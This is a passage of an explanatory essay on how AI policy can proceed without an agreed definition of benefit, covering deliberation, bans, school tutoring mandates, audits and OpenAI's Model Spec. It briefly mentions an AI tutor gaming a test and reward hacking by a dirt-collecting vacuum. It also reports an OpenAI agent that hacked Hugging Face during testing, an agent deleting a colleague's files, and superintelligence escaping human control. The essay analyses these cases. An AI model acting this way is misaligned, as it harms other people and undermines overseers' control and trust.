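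The rich players were protected because the others needed their coins. Illustrators whose style an image generator can copy have no such leverage, so a majority that wants cheap pictures can safely ignore them. The usual reply is that democracies also have rights that majorities can't vote away, and Koster and colleagues suggest building similar protections into what an AI system optimises. But someone has to decide which rights to protect, and the courts that usually do this are not very democratic.

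After participants criticised its first statement, the Habermas Machine gave minority views more influence than their share of the group would give them. Some people would consider this fair and others a mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the system could also misread people who write in non-standard English. Its predictions of their votes would then be less accurate than its predictions for everyone else.

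### What citizens need to know

Autor, who reviewed Kasy's book, compares AI with traffic, where people don't need to be automotive engineers to vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk. The comparison supports Kasy on questions such as whether AI companies should respect copyright, which is Autor's example. It works less well for systems that nobody has used yet. Voters know roughly what happens when a car hits a pedestrian, but neither they nor the experts have seen what ten years with an AI companion does to a teenager.

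Informing people takes time. The players in the investment game had four minutes to vote, while Irish citizens heard from all sides over many months. Even a well-informed assembly is better at some tasks than others. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* concludes that citizens can develop sound norms on safety and responsibility but shouldn't diagnose the technical causes of an accident, because that requires specialist knowledge and sharing the details with them could create risks.

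This suggests a division of labour in which citizens choose the weights and experts estimate the effects. In the ten-person economy, an assembly that cared most about the worst-off would choose option B, relying on economists' forecast that C would leave one worker at 35. If C would actually leave that worker at 46, the assembly would have chosen the wrong technology by its own standard. Letting the public decide therefore solves the problem of weights but not the knowledge problem. It also gives experts some hidden power, since an economist who wants C can bias her forecast in its favour. Assemblies can reduce this risk by hearing experts who disagree.

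### People who can't take part

Decisions about AI affect many people who have no vote on them. Anthropic's participants were all American adults, but people around the world use Claude. One option is to sample people worldwide. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists others, including linked local dialogues and adding AI as a topic to deliberations already planned. OpenAI has also raised the possibility of several sets of defaults reflecting different values, which companies could assign by country. Country-specific defaults would work for how bluntly a chatbot discusses religion, but they would not help foreign translators who lose their income because another country's citizens voted for cheaper translation. A worldwide vote would include those translators, but few governments would agree to let foreigners outvote their own citizens.

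Future people can't be included in any sample of the public. An assembly could appoint some members to argue on their behalf, but nobody could check whether those members were right about what future people will want. Companies answer to customers and investors, and governments answer to voters, so neither represents future people any better. The absence of future people matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. Later generations can still change how chatbots talk or what a school's software rewards, but they can't easily remove the carbon that a gas-fired data centre has emitted.

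## How can policy proceed without an agreed definition of benefit?

Governments and companies have to act on AI before people agree on what counts as a benefit. A vague aim can get people with different theories of benefit to sign the same document, but an official deciding whether to allow a product needs something more definite. She could forbid what nearly everyone considers harmful, set a narrow, measurable target, have assessors apply a list of criteria, or let people decide for themselves what they want from AI.

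### Forbidding agreed harms

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that governments should reduce avoidable suffering instead of trying to maximise happiness. People with different ideals can still agree that hunger and disease are bad. Someone in pain also has a claim on other people's help, while someone who is doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. A government that pursues an ideal society tends to silence people who want a different one, whereas a government that tackles one evil at a time can see whether a remedy worked and try another if it didn't.

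The philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Popper in 1958 that a ruler whose only aim was to reduce suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly if he could. This objection defeats Popper's principle as a complete theory of right and wrong, but it is weaker against the principle as a guide for governments, which also recognise people's rights.

The European Union's AI Act partly follows Popper's approach. It bans several uses of AI, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring the emotions of pupils or employees. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, the bans took effect in February 2025, six months before the rules on general-purpose models, and the EU has since revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk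 systems. Lawmakers could agree on a short list of bans without agreeing what AI is for. But the ban on inferring emotions has an exception for medical and safety uses, so they still had to decide that some benefits outweighed the harm.

A policy that forbids harm also needs a baseline for measuring it. Suppose a health service is considering replacing the nurses on its telephone helpline with software. In a typical year, the nurses miss 50 emergencies and the software would miss 30. The nurses would also have missed 18 of those 30 and caught the other 12. Compared with perfect care, the software harms 30 people, but compared with what the nurses would have done for each caller, it harms 12 and helps 32. A rule against making anyone worse off would forbid the software, even though it would miss 20 fewer emergencies a year.

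Officials have a further reason to reject the software, because if they approve it, the 12 callers or their families can complain, and newspapers will print their names. The 32 people it would have saved will never know that a rejection harmed them. Popper's principle doesn't justify this bias, because an untreated heart attack is avoidable suffering regardless of who failed to prevent it. Governments that follow the principle must count the suffering that a ban leaves in place, which requires the same uncertain forecasts as promoting a benefit.

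### A measurable mandate for schools

A government can also replace its general aim with a narrow one. "AI in schools should benefit pupils" gives a head teacher no way to tell whether she has complied. A mandate for one AI maths tutor could specify seven things:

| Part of the mandate | What it might specify |
|---|---|
| Pupils | Everyone aged 11 to 14 who is enrolled in September at 60 volunteer schools |
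| Outcome | Marks out of 100 on a maths test that pupils sit without AI, three months after they stop using the tutor |
| Comparison | 30 schools, drawn by lot, get the tutor, and the other 30 spend the same money on human tutoring |
| Minimum gain | An average of 3 marks more than in the comparison schools |
| Floor | The fifth of pupils with the lowest marks in September do no worse than the same fifth in the comparison schools |
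| Evaluator | A university team that the vendor doesn't pay and that publishes its method in advance |
| Failure | The district ends the contract and pays for human tutoring instead |

Suppose the schools with the AI tutor finish 4 marks ahead on average, well above the minimum. The evaluators then find that the lowest fifth finished 1 mark behind and everyone else 5.25 marks ahead. The tutor therefore fails, and the district ends the contract and pays for human tutoring instead. A district that cared only about the average would have kept the tutor. The mandate still requires a choice between social welfare functions, but it makes that choice small and specific enough for parents to argue about.

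A harmless tutor can fail a floor because some groups will do badly by luck. If the district set floors for ten groups, and each group had a 5% chance of appearing to lose from a harmless tutor, the tutor would fail at least one floor about 40% of the time, assuming the groups' results were independent. A district that wants to protect many groups needs a larger trial or has to tolerate small losses.

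There is little evidence on which to base such mandates. A Stanford review that Education Week reported in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

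The two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of AI in September 2026. New York City banned pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from using generative AI in school for one year. It also banned pupils of every age from using chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support. Los Angeles blocked generative AI on pupils' devices in all grades while officials write a policy (The Korea Times, *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC*, 2026).

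A temporary ban is a reasonable response to so little evidence, since pupils lose at most a year with tools whose value nobody has established. But New York's rule is blunt because it depends on a pupil's age, while the Stanford findings suggest that what the software does matters more. With some exceptions, such as for pupils in special education and those learning English, the rule treats a program that explains fractions the same way as one that writes essays.

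Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs an education nonprofit and once led schools in the city, told Education Week (*New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, 2026) that poor children will suffer because better-off families will teach theirs to use AI at home. He assumes that using AI early helps children, which the review left uncertain. If he is right, the ban denies a benefit to the pupils whom the mandate's floor is meant to protect, a kind of loss that policymakers overlook when they prohibit something.

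The city has promised to assess the ban's effects, but this will be hard. The rule covers every elementary and middle school at once, so no similar school in the district can serve as a comparison. New York also stopped giving devices to its youngest pupils and recommended daily screen limits of 30 minutes for grades three to five and 45 minutes for grades six to eight. If reading scores rise next summer, officials won't know which change was responsible. They could learn much more by letting 30 schools, chosen at random, use one approved tutor.

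Both districts have changed their minds before. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, they blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it by May and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Both shifts came too soon for a trial lasting a school year to have informed them. If a mandate specified in advance what would count as success, it would be harder to change policy whenever the public mood or the mayor changed.

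The bans may also be difficult to enforce. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Google now summarises search results with generative AI by default. Los Angeles told its pupils not to interact with the summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that supports the bans, says it is lazy to argue that AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try. She is right that a partial ban can still stop pupils from using a chatbot to do homework in class, but it will be harder to evaluate.

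### Gaming the target

When policy sets a measurable target, people can improve the measurement without improving what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control.

Suppose a district judges schools by how many pupils score at least 60, and a teacher has 100 hours to spare. Raising a pupil's score from 58 to 60 takes 5 hours, and raising one from 35 to 60 takes 80. She can bring twenty pupils up to 60 by helping those who are nearly there, or one by helping someone who is far behind. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago. After officials there began judging schools by the share of pupils who met a set standard, scores rose in the middle of the range but not among the pupils who were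 furthest behind. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt also estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

An AI tutor could game a target without anyone intending it. If its makers train it to raise scores on a particular test, it may learn to drill the types of question that come up every year, whether or not pupils understand them. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might dump the dirt out and collect it again.

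The maths mandate guards against several of these tricks. It uses the average instead of a pass mark, so a mark gained by a weak pupil counts as much as any other. It includes everyone enrolled in September, so schools gain nothing by moving weak pupils out before the test. The evaluators can keep the questions secret, and the three-month delay reduces the reward for cramming. These rules don't protect what the test leaves out. A school could raise its maths marks by cutting history lessons, or the tutor could leave pupils less willing to struggle with a problem alone. The district could measure those effects too, but each extra measure adds cost and another chance of failing by luck.

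### Scores and audits

When effects are too varied for a single test, assessors can judge them against a list of criteria. Züger and colleagues designed such an audit for AI projects that claim to serve the public. The auditors read a project's documents, consult independent experts in its field and hold four main interviews, two with someone who runs the organisation and two with someone who leads the technical work. The interviews cover 218 questions, from who pays for the project to how the team collected its data. The auditors then rate the project on 32 criteria, using five colours from red to green.

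The questions are specific enough for auditors to find real faults. Asking how a team divided its data between training and testing might have led them to the duplicated records in Salta's pregnancy prediction system. But all four main interviews are with the project's leaders, who have to agree to the audit. The auditors speak to users and other affected people only when they consider it necessary, so the people who would know most about a wrongful refusal of benefits may have no part in the rating.

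Governments can be assessed in a similar way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* sets out 25 criteria for a country's AI policy, including societal benefit, and has assessors score the details from 1, for no provision, to 5, for a fully specified one. They must cite the legal text behind each score and mark an item as unscorable if they can't tell whether a provision exists. The scores describe only what governments have written, so a country could get a 5 for a programme that fails.

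Someone using such a framework still has to decide what matters. By default, societal benefit counts for 4% of the total, so a government that went from ignoring it to specifying it fully would raise its overall score by only 0.16. A country that scored 4, 3, 3, 4 and 1 in the five categories would get the same total, 3.0, as one that scored 3 in all of them. The framework's designers know this and want readers to start with the separate categories. Züger and colleagues instead rank environmental goals above social ones and social goals above economic ones. A project that raised poor people's incomes but used a lot of electricity might do well under one scheme and badly under the other.

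Nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach the same scores. Suppose a law pays for AI in rural clinics and names the ministry in charge, but sets no date for checking the results. One assessor might call this a partial provision and give it a 3, while another might call it clear and give it a 4. The framework's designers propose measuring agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, calculated before the assessors discuss their scores. If two assessors agree on 70 of 100 items and would be expected to agree on 40 by chance, kappa is (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 0.5. A weighted version treats the gap between a 3 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than the gap between a 1 and a 5.

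The designers have not yet run this test on complete national policies. Züger and colleagues had finished two of 15 planned audits, and want to write best-case and worst-case descriptions so that auditors use the colours consistently. At the National Science Foundation, a second set of reviewers would have changed about a quarter of funding decisions, which suggests that close agreement is unlikely without a lot of training. Agreement wouldn't prove the scores right either, since the judges of the gym programmes were too optimistic as a group. A scoring scheme does reliably add a written reason for each judgement, which someone who disagrees can check.

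### Leaving the choice to users

A company can also build AI that helps people pursue their own aims, without defining benefit. OpenAI has moved furthest in this direction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own. The reason given is that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be making moral judgments for everyone. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without asking the user to justify it.

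In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the other four as minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. Faithfulness means more than following a user's literal words. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually want as her decision.

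OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states the same idea as a social aim, that AI should "maximize human empowerment". This aim has advantages over a company's own theory of the good. People usually know their aims better than a distant planner, as Hayek argued about prices and production, and two users with opposite values can use the same model. It also limits the influence of the company's moral opinions on hundreds of millions of people.

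Under the tobacco plan, the founder gets what he wants, but some of the harm falls on children who breathe other people's smoke. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is direct alignment without social alignment. OpenAI could reply that regulating tobacco is a legislature's job, and that a chatbot that refused to help would only be imposing its maker's view. That argument is persuasive where laws exist and work, but less so for new uses of AI that no legislature has considered.

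OpenAI does set some limits to protect other people. Neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, which mostly forbid helping with catastrophic harm, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. These rules apply Popper's approach to a product and, like that approach, miss harms that are small, legal and spread over many people.

Another protection limits side effects, such as an AI agent deleting a colleague's files when someone asks it to free up space. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision moved this rule from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. He regrets the change, but relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also complains more broadly that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers,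 so they give little guidance in hard cases.

A model can hurt other people whether or not it is faithful. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised the guidelines after one of its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI hadn't wanted that, so a more faithful agent wouldn't have done it. But faithfulness doesn't protect other people when the harm comes from doing what the user wants.

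Even when every user gets what she asks for, they can all end up worse off. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and each has a 10% chance. One of them pays $20 for an AI system that improves her application and doubles her chance. The others notice and buy it too. Everyone's chance is 10% again, and together they have spent $2,000. Like the students who stayed on TikTok, each made a sensible choice and would rather nobody had the option. Serving individual intent can't fix this, because each user wants everyone to stop, and no single user can ask for that.

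To "maximize" empowerment, someone still has to decide how much each person's power counts. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both negotiate with AI, and the landlord can afford a better system that wins him another $50 a month. His power to pursue his aims has grown and hers has shrunk, so whether total empowerment rose depends on how the two are weighted. OpenAI (2026) said in its June policy agenda that it believes AI can empower everyone and "that society as a whole will benefit from this". The landlord's gain at the tenant's expense is a reason not to assume this in general. OpenAI also promises in the agenda to resist AI's potential to concentrate power in a few hands, which requires a judgement about how power should be distributed that no user's instructions could supply.

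OpenAI also accepts that individual choice needs collective limits. Its *Our principles* describes possible periods when the company would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. The November statement goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The threshold would be measurable, but developers could game it by using later training or better tools to make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

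Limits on how powerful AI systems can be would apply to everyone who wanted a more powerful system, including people who would use it to cure a disease. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI may be right, but it can't defend that position by pointing to what each user intends, because someone has to decide for everybody how much future benefit to give up for control.
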